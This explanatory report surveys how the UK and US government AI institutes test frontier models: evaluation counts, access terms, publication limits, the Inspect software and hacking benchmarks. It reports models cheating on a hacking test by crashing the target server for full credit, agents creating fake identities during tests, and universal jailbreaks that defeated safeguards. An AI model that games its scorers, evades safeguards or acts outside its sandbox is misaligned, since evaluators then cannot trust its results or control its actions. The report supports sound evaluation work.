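UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the testing period as two years and calls the institute's testing team the largest in any government-backed AI body. The American centre, CAISI, had completed "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If the American count goes back to November 2023, each body has averaged roughly 15 or 16 a year, but these rates are not directly comparable because the UK count is of systems and the American count is of evaluations.

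A model is a particular set of trained weights. A system is a model plus everything around it, such as tools, standing instructions and filters that block dangerous requests. Whoever counts evaluations decides how much testing work makes up one evaluation.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a count of evaluations can depend on what is counted. The 21-page report is about one open-weight Chinese model, so it could reasonably count as one evaluation of one model. But the centre also tested at least six other models for comparison. It ran two of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both with and without their outer filters, which brings the total to at least nine systems. It used nine benchmarks for ability and three more for security and safeguards. The summary table of abilities alone has 44 scores, each for one model on one benchmark. If every score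 counted as an evaluation, this report alone would have exceeded the total that NIST gave two months earlier for all the centre's evaluations to date.

NIST presumably used a larger unit but did not define it. Its total of "more than 40" covers all the work mentioned in NIST's preceding sentence, which lists pre-deployment evaluations, post-deployment assessments and "other research". NIST did not give a separate count for tests before release.

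Public documents set only loose limits on how many of the centre's first 40 evaluations took place before release. By May 2026 the centre and its predecessor had published about five reports on particular developers' models. Two of these, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, described tests before release. The other three covered models that were already out: the DeepSeek group, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, according to NIST. NIST also said that the 40 evaluations included "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", which adds at least two. If the count goes back to 2024, between four and about 37 of the 40 came before release, a range too wide to support any claim about early access. On the same count, about seven in eight evaluations left no public report, so counting publications badly understates how much testing the centre has done.

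The British total of 30 systems has the same gap. The government says the institute has helped developers fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use, but it does not say how many of the 30 this applies to.

Even an exact count of pre-release tests is hard to interpret without the number of important releases that year. Ten tests would be an excellent record if there were 12 important releases but a poor one if there were 60. A testing body could publish both numbers each year without naming models or revealing test questions.

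### The American testing agreements

The first two American testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. In May 2026 a Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that both were "ongoing" under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). On 5 May, the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release, including in classified environments, and to do other research with the developers. Staff from other agencies may take part in evaluations through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, which makes the count harder to interpret as a measure of the centre's own capacity.

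NIST's announcement sets no minimum number of models or days. The increase from two signatories to five therefore shows that more developers are willing to cooperate, but not that the centre tests more models. The centre's budget did not grow with the announcement, so the three additional developers might only have lengthened the queue for testing.

Checking what the developers promised has also become harder. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the centre had removed documents about the agreements from public view.

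### System cards as a second source

Developers' publications can confirm or correct a government's count of the models it tested. Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major model, and many cards name the outside groups that did some of the testing. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 names both the British and American institutes as having tested the model before release. Neither institute published a report on that work, so a count based only on government reports would omit it.

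The developer writes the system card, chooses what to include, and benefits from having a government's name in it. It can use the same words to describe three days of shallow access and a month of deep access. When a card and a government statement agree, they establish little more than that a test took place.

Government reports on 2026 models also contain some of the same evidence. CAISI scored Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running all three without the filters that ordinary users face. Only the developer can supply such versions, so both companies clearly helped the centre. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with malicious questions that OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

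Government access to these three models is well established, but its timing is not. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were already public when the American centre finished its report in July, and it may have tested them only for comparison with GLM-5.2.

### Depth of access

Pre-release evaluations can differ so much in depth that adding them together makes little sense. The simplest measure of depth is the number of days of access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a framework under which developers may give the government access up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The illustrative team of 30 testers could complete two full evaluations in 30 days and seven in 90. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that hands over a model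 two days before launch would also meet the terms.

NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The GLM-5.2 report is more specific about which safeguards were removed. Most commercial models have both filters that block dangerous exchanges and training that makes the model itself refuse. For its tests of ability, the centre used American models without the filters, but every model kept its trained refusals. A model that could write an attack but refused to would have lost points, so the scores may be somewhat low.

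CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusal behaviour either, although it had the weights on its own servers and methods for doing this are well known. It therefore described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Leaving the refusals in place was reasonable for a report that compares models under similar conditions, but it means the report doesn't show what a determined attacker could obtain from GLM-5.2.

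Testers also benefit from reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the final answer. With an open-weight model, they can see all of this reasoning. When they send questions to a developer's servers, as the centre did for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the developer decides how much of it to return. Testing bodies seldom report in their published evaluations which kind of access they had, though doing so would take only one line.

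Access can also limit a test for practical reasons. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran only a selection of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for any other model. UK AISI planned to test it more fully once Moonshot had published the weights, when the model could no longer be recalled.

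The measure closest to an outcome is whether a finding changed the release, and the British test of GPT-5.5 is the best documented case from 2026. The institute's specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got prohibited answers to every malicious hacking question OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to Digital Watch, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that the update fixed the problem. In a count of models tested, GPT-5.5 still counts the same as a model whose updated safeguards the institute had attacked again and failed to break.

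### The June 2026 order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the American centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo, relaying the story, described this as a pause while the administration put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The centre was to keep testing internally and working with other agencies.

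This was because officials worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A public report can add to that danger by showing attackers which model is best at a task and where its safeguards fail. The executive order had also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and publishing similar scores might have undermined that process.

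This argument is strongest for unreleased American models, and the centre was not publishing reports on those anyway. Every model report NIST has listed since June 2025 covers a Chinese model. A report on an open-weight model gives attackers little that they couldn't find out in an afternoon, but the defenders who read it may not have time to run such tests themselves.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar case in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency had expertise the country needed. But he argued that open findings help the whole field of AI research, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

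Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a narrower complaint in a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although under the administration's own AI Action Plan it was supposed to study them and, "as appropriate", publish the results. He also objected to the lack of a permanent director and asked for answers by 1 September.

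The documents support Khanna's account. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards, but not propaganda.

The centre had published at least three assessments of models since the order when ABC News carried an Associated Press report in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". The evidence doesn't support a broader claim that the centre stopped publishing altogether.

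| Model | Released | Assessment published | Days | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July | 31 | General ability, hacking, agent security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July | 7 | Hacking (preliminary, with UK AISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September | 34 | Hacking |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own study of the model, gives the date of the GLM-5.3 assessment. The centre has also published draft guidance on testing methods since the order. Most likely, the instruction applied only to some subjects and some models, or officials relaxed it for Chinese models after a few weeks. The Associated Press may also have meant reports that nobody outside government has seen. Its statement is wrong if it means that publication ended in June, but it is right about propaganda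 and about reports devoted to American models, though those reports had stopped appearing long before the order.

The episode is still useful as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing while leaving most others alone. The centre published no model assessments for more than five weeks after news of the order broke, but its ability to test had not fallen. It completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, in the middle of that period and only 22 days after Z.ai released the model (CAISI, 2026). Anyone judging the centre by its publications alone would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped working.

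A count over a longer period is misleading in the opposite direction, because it suggests that the order to stop publishing increased the centre's output. The centre published about three model reports in the eight months before the order and at least three in the three and a half months after it, so its monthly rate more than doubled. The increase was probably due to Chinese companies releasing several strong models that summer.

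The experiment has serious limitations. The centre's director resigned in July, so any later change in its work could have more than one cause. Secrecy may also erode ability too slowly to show within five weeks. Outsiders can only find mistakes in work they can see. In its July report, the centre gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 listed GLM-5.2's score as 24%. The difference is more than twice the standard error in the July report. Different settings may explain it, but readers can question the difference only because both scores are public.

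When a government publishes less, readers have to rely more on companies' own studies. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The finding may well be accurate, but it comes from a company comparing a competitor's product with its own. Official assessments are valuable partly because the testers have no commercial interest in the result.

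Future counts may be even harder to interpret. The centre's current mandate is to lead NIST's "unclassified evaluations", while the executive order gives the classified work to other agencies. If tests of the most capable models move to those agencies, the centre's total could fall while the government as a whole tests more. Outsiders don't know the rules for this work either. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for key documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House later declined to hand them over.

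The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is under no such order, and its public record that summer was fuller. It included the Kimi K3 assessment, new evaluation software, and an account of the incident in which AI agents had acted against real people. But the institute also holds results back. Some of the comparisons in its July 2026 findings on open-weight models came from internal tests it had run in 2025, so a chart of British output by publication date would show that work at least six months after it was done.

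## Inspect and other open testing software

A testing body can publish its testing software even if it keeps the results secret. UK AISI released Inspect, a free framework for testing language models, on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes it as the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. JJ Allaire, who founded the company behind the programming tool RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). Anyone can read the code and a dated record of changes to it, so outsiders can examine this part of the institute's work unusually closely.

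### One test from dataset to log

A test in Inspect is called a "task" and has three main parts. The dataset is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or instructions for grading. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and the scorer grades that answer.

UK AISI's official documentation, *Inspect*, gives a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person can recognise someone else's false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The dataset lists "pantry" as the correct answer.

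The solver in this example prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has it criticise and revise that answer. Because the result may be a whole paragraph, the scorer uses another call to a language model to judge whether that answer agrees with the correct one. The code is about ten lines long and doesn't specify a model. The tester names the model in the command that starts the run, and can put the same questions to another company's model by changing that name.

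Inspect can't check whether a test's questions are good. In one sample question in the documentation, Hannah moved the sweater herself, so her belief about where it is is true. The other asks only where some boots were at the beginning. A model could answer both without recognising a false belief. Such questions are useful as controls, but a tester who averaged them with the rest would get a misleading score without any warning from the software.

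Tests of dangerous abilities usually give the model tools. UK AISI documents a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model explores a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The solver is an agent, a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and tries again. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the hidden text. The tester also makes elicitation decisions by setting limits, in this case three attempts and 30 messages, so a model that needed 40 messages to find the text would fail.

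The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Inspect runs outside it and sends in the commands that the model requests. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* lets testers choose between ordinary containers, larger networks of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk work. They separately decide which tools the model gets, how strongly to protect the host computer, and whether the model can reach outside networks. The agents that created fake identities during the institute's tests in summer 2026 must have had a route to the internet, and stronger protection of the host would not have closed it.

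Each run leaves a log of what the model wrote, which tools it used and how it scored. In late 2025, the American centre, CAISI, built a system on Inspect that gave these logs to several AI reviewers, along with a list of known ways to cheat (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). NIST reported that on one internal hacking test, models had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs. They had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the automatic scorer had given them full credit.

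### What outsiders can count

Some of the figures below come from the AI Security Institute and from three websites that track open-source projects, Ecosyste.ms, Good First Issue and pepy.tech (*inspect-ai*). Others come from two sources on Inspect Evals, Inspect's companion collection of ready-made tests. These are its maintainers' *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) and Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

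| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stars (users' bookmarks) | 596 (October 2024) | 2,170 (June 2026) |
| Forks (copies under other accounts) | 108 (October 2024) | 550 (June 2026) |
| Contributors to Inspect | Over 50 (November 2024) | Over 240 (June 2026) |
| Downloads in a month | 1.9 million (about September 2025) | 3.7 million (August or September 2026) |
| Ready-made evaluations | Over 70 (July 2025) | Over 120 (May 2026) |

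UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows frequent updates, with 11 versions listed between 6 and 31 October 2026. The content of these versions is better evidence than their number, since a version can be trivial (the entry for 12 October reads only "Internal improvements"). That month the maintainers added support for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. They also corrected a scorer that gave full marks when the correct answer was effectively blank, and fixed a gap that let an agent's commands go unrecorded. These fixes show that someone is looking for faults and correcting them. They also mean that some results from earlier versions may be wrong, which is a good reason to record the version used in every test.

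The number of contributors to Inspect is a poor guide to how the work is divided. By about September 2025, 155 authors had submitted 1,613 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), according to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*. Two people, using three accounts, had submitted 1,000 of them, and Allaire alone had submitted 655, or 41% of the total. Inspect would have lost most of its development if those two had stopped contributing.

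Institute staff are also hard to distinguish from outside contributors. Among the 15 most active accounts, those whose names point to the institute or its parent department submitted 306 pull requests, about 19% of the total. But Allaire used both a personal account and an institute one, so account names don't reliably show who paid for the work. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which builds many of the tools around Inspect. Activity in the repository in 2026 therefore partly reflects Meridian's engineering strength, and it could stay high even if the institute's own team shrank.

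Downloads are the weakest of these measures. They include automated traffic, such as company servers that reinstall the package every time they check their code. Pepy.tech's breakdown by version adds up to about 24 million downloads in a recent quarter, or eight million a month, but the site counted only 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. This drop over the summer did not reflect a similar fall in anyone's ability to test models. Even without automated traffic, downloads would mostly measure how many people in universities and companies want to run tests, which has little to do with how well the British government runs them.

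The number of ready-made evaluations depends on what is counted. In May 2026, the maintainers counted more than 120 evaluations containing more than 200 tasks. In June, the institute described the collection as "200+ pre-built evaluations", while a UK AISI list from February put it at over 1,000.

### Who uses Inspect

Adoption by serious users is harder to fake than stars or downloads, because an organisation takes a risk when it rebuilds its work around someone else's software. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, expected to spend weeks moving its existing tests to Inspect, to find new bugs on the way, and to wait longer for new features than it had with its own software (*Apollo is adopting Inspect*). It switched anyway after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, another independent evaluator, runs its tests on a platform it built on top of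 Inspect.

UK AISI names only one government user of Inspect, the American centre, though it says other government institutions use it too. UK AISI helped the centre adopt the sandboxes, and the centre later advised on the design of Inspect Scout, a log-analysis tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs (CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*). Husain lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the developer of Grok among the companies that have adopted Inspect.

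Some users also build extensions for Inspect. UK AISI's February 2026 list shows 20. The institute made six, Meridian made seven, and others, including Anthropic and Hugging Face, made the remaining seven. This is good evidence that the original design was sound, because outsiders rarely extend software that doesn't work.

### What a new testing body would still lack

The American evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much results can depend on things that Inspect doesn't supply, such as private tests. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for both of its software engineering tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek's model solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%, a gap of seven percentage points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not released, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 34 points.

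The two tests measure different skills, and the public one is closer to saturation, so secrecy may not fully explain the difference. But the private tests did change the conclusion. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about level with American models released two months earlier, while the centre placed it about eight months behind. A government that had only just installed Inspect could have run SWE-Bench Verified, but it would not have had PortBench or staff who knew that such a test was needed.

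It would also have needed the hardware. The centre ran DeepSeek's model on rented high-end processors and first reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. In June 2026 UK AISI published a guide to this supporting work. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides it into five layers: the testing framework, isolation, a controlled connection to model providers, the researchers' own computing platform, and the capacity to host very large open-weight models. Inspect is the first layer, and its sandboxes belong to the second. The institute spent two years building all five. Another government can now copy parts of them, which may save months, but it still has to hire people to run the systems and persuade developers to hand over unreleased models.

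Even ready-made tests need checking before use. In September 2025, six UK AISI staff and two from the American centre sent detailed feedback on Inspect Evals to Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that then maintained it. According to the summary in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, users distrusted some of the tests enough to repeat the quality checks themselves. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured, and produced a score that looked normal. A new team may publish such scores because it lacks the experience to catch the errors.

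### Two American tools

NIST released its own testing software, Dioptra, in 2024. It is free to download and helps developers understand certain data risks in AI models, as Miliard reported in *NIST unveils new open source platform for AI safety assessments*. In December 2025, however, NIST's AI centre described Britain's Inspect as the framework it "uses to run evaluations". The two tools have different purposes, so this doesn't show that Dioptra works badly. But a scorecard that gives each country a point for publishing a tool would be misleading, because it would leave out the fact that another government's testers use Britain's.

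On NIST's newer platform, AITE, developers submit their models and NIST runs them on unseen data, according to Defense One (2026). AITE therefore supplies the hidden questions that Inspect leaves to its users. It started in summer 2026 with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, none of which tests the dangerous abilities that concern the centre. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a limited number of outside models (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The nearest equivalent to Inspect's stars and downloads would be the number of developers who submit models and how many return with their next one.

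### Whether open tools outlast institutions

One argument for open tools is that they survive political change. Inspect's licence lets anyone copy and modify the code, so no minister can withdraw it. Development continued after the Conservative government that released it lost power two months later, the institute changed its name in 2025, and Allaire moved on. The repository is still in an account named after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which was abolished nine months before the repository was created. The American centre has also benefited, because it did not have to rebuild its testing framework when it lost its directors in 2026.

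However, the licence preserves only the code, which soon stops working if nobody maintains it. Model providers change how outside software connects to their models, and by September 2025 an update to one widely used library had stopped some of the ready-made tests from running. Money for this maintenance has been scarce. That autumn, Arcadia Impact asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, and got enough for 1.2. It appealed for another $50,000, which private donors provided. Another developer, whose work Meridian used in two of its packages, was raising $10,000 at a time to pay for each month's work (Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*).

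In May 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations because checking everything in a single package was "not sustainable". They now only list tests that others host and maintain. By November, another nonprofit, Generality Labs, was maintaining the collection and accepting changes only from pre-approved contributors, as UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) shows. The project has continued beyond its original arrangements, but with less central checking of new tests.

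Software also can't act on test results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes an institution's resilience, its ability to keep working under stress, from its authority to correct or halt an AI system. Open tools help only with resilience. If UK AISI closed, METR could run the same hacking test and get the same log. It would not inherit the institute's access to ministers or to secret information about threats, and it could not order a developer to delay a release.

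## How good the tests are: evidence from experiments

Inspect lets the tester decide how long a model may work and how hard to push it. UK AISI has published several experiments, mostly with hacking tasks, on how these choices affect results. Some of the experiments cast doubt on UK AISI's own earlier figures.

### How much computing a test allows

To keep costs down, testers usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run that reaches the cap stops, and the task counts as failed. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, describes what happened when the institute raised the cap.

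In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task without feedback and five more with automatic feedback on whether its answers were right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when it ran out of room for its notes, it replaced the older ones with a summary. The researchers added earlier results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and results for five models on The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack, with a cap of 100 million. The whole study covered 12 models.

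Measured hacking ability rose steeply with the token budget. The institute expresses this ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million cap, so even the higher scores are lower bounds.

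Other subjects varied much more.

| Test | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

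The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and differed widely between models. The briefing reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software tests, but it measured from one million tokens and the paper from much higher caps, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Most of the benefit in software comes below the caps testers already use. In medicine, every model had stopped improving within the usual cap.

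A low token cap makes models fail the longest tasks first, because those tasks need the most tokens. The institute estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A body that stopped at 2.5 million would have concluded that no model could take over the network. That would have been accurate for its own test, but the body would have misjudged the risk, since an attacker can pay for more tokens.

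A low token cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released in the year before the briefing, time horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to just under three.

Hacking tests with a high token cap are not especially expensive. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a 50-million-token cap, and a maximum of under $60. Running 71 tasks five times each would then cost about $3,550, which is less than the cost of two days of one employee's time at IFP's prices. Newer models may cost more per run, but cost alone would not justify keeping a low cap on hacking tests.

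The same study is also the best evidence that the effect is real. UK AISI and Irregular each used their own private tasks, and Irregular limited the number of steps instead of tokens. Both still found that success kept rising with the budget, particularly for newer models.

Automatic feedback on whether the models had succeeded may have raised their hacking scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with such feedback but only nine without it. Giving feedback seems reasonable in a hacking test, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

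Later in July 2026, the AI Security Institute again used a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it compared open-weight and closed models on 70 hacking tasks. This kept the results comparable with older ones. But if closed models would have gained more than open-weight models from a higher cap, open-weight models are further behind than the four to seven months the institute reported, at least for users who can pay for the extra tokens.

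### How quickly models outgrow a test

The institute also keeps the low cap because its short hacking tasks have become too easy. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, success rates without the cap were so high that time horizons could not be calculated. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. The 14-hour horizon in the July briefing is therefore longer than any task in the set as it stood in May, and it depends on a curve fitted to shorter tasks.

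Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, were meant to be harder. In March 2026 the institute published results for seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower imitates industrial control systems. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 of that range's 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, but could not complete Cooling Tower. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten.

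The institute warned in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show which of the strongest models is better. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* supports that view and recommends tests with active defenders.

The institute responded with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build. The institute worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) put the totals at 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2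 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

A configuration error in the range's router gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. No model has therefore been shown to beat the range as its designers planned it. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, in which case the advantage alone was not enough to beat the range. The error still counts against the test, because it remained after five months of work and an outside review. The institute's technical report discloses the error and other ways the range was easier than a real network. The models' safeguards were off, no staff were watching for intruders,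 and one standard Windows protection was disabled because it worked badly in the simulation.

A test's time to saturation is the time between its first use and the point at which the best models complete it almost every time. For the Zero Energy range, that time was zero. UK AISI had published other tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so a model that could complete the range already existed when the institute first ran GPT-6.2 Astra on it in November. The range would have been ideal for distinguishing GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but completions alone could not distinguish the two Astra models.

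Build time matters just as much. If a range takes five months to build and stays useful for two, a body needs two or three teams building at once to always have one useful range. Comparing build time with useful life is a more concrete measure of whether a body can keep up than total headcount, and it needs only two dates for each test.

But a long time to saturation is not always a good sign. A body could make a test last for years by making it impossibly hard, but it would learn nothing if every model scored zero. Time to saturation is more informative alongside the share of a body's current tests on which the newest model scores between, say, 10% and 90%. Testers can also learn more from a saturated test by measuring the time and money each model needs. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100% on Zero Energy, but the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and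 cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less.

A model that completes a hard range has at least the ability the range requires, even if the test is saturated. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. But a testing body can't use a saturated test to measure how much more capable the next model is.

### What the institute could measure by late 2025

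UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compiles results from two years of tests and is the fullest public record of what the institute could measure at that point.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Success on software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
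| Success on tasks a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above (2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level hacking task. But models still struggled with the second and third stages of a nine-stage range. Zero Energy was solved less than a year later, so these results were soon out of date.

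Several results reflect well on the testers. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the institute's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Without that baseline, it would be unclear whether a model's score of 50% was alarming. The institute also checked in a laboratory that selected protocols written by models were feasible. This is unusually direct evidence of construct validity, since it compares a test score with the result the score is meant to predict.

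The safeguard results are harder to interpret. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. This shows that its staff are skilled, but a pass-or-fail result can't distinguish between systems when they all fail, and a hacking test that every model completes has the same problem. The time needed to find a jailbreak is more useful, and the better defended of two systems took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. That comparison covers only biological misuse, and the institute found much less progress on safeguards for some other systems and subjects. More capable models also don't necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so a body has to test safeguards separately from capability.

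The time needed to defeat a safeguard also depends on the attackers' skill. If the institute lost its best specialists, the remaining staff would take longer to break the same system, and safeguards would appear to have improved. A testing body could correct for this by having each new team attack an old system whose weaknesses it has not seen. If the new team needs 20 hours to break a system that its predecessors broke in seven, then its taking a long time to break a new model is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

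The report also measures the effect of elicitation unusually clearly. Two weeks of concentrated work on a model's prompts and tools raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. Two weeks is almost half of a 30-day testing window, so a body that gets a model late may have to publish the lower score it gets without that work.

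One prominent estimate in the December report was soon out of date. The report gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, and called this an upper bound. By February 2026, the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months. It published that estimate in May and reported that two further models had exceeded the trend. The change came partly from new models, so it is not simply the correction of a mistake. But a minister who planned around the December figure would have expected task length to grow about 2.8 times over the following year, whereas the newer estimate implies about 5.9 times.

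Most of these results describe a model working alone. Governments also need to know the model's uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with it than without it. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three would have succeeded with a model.

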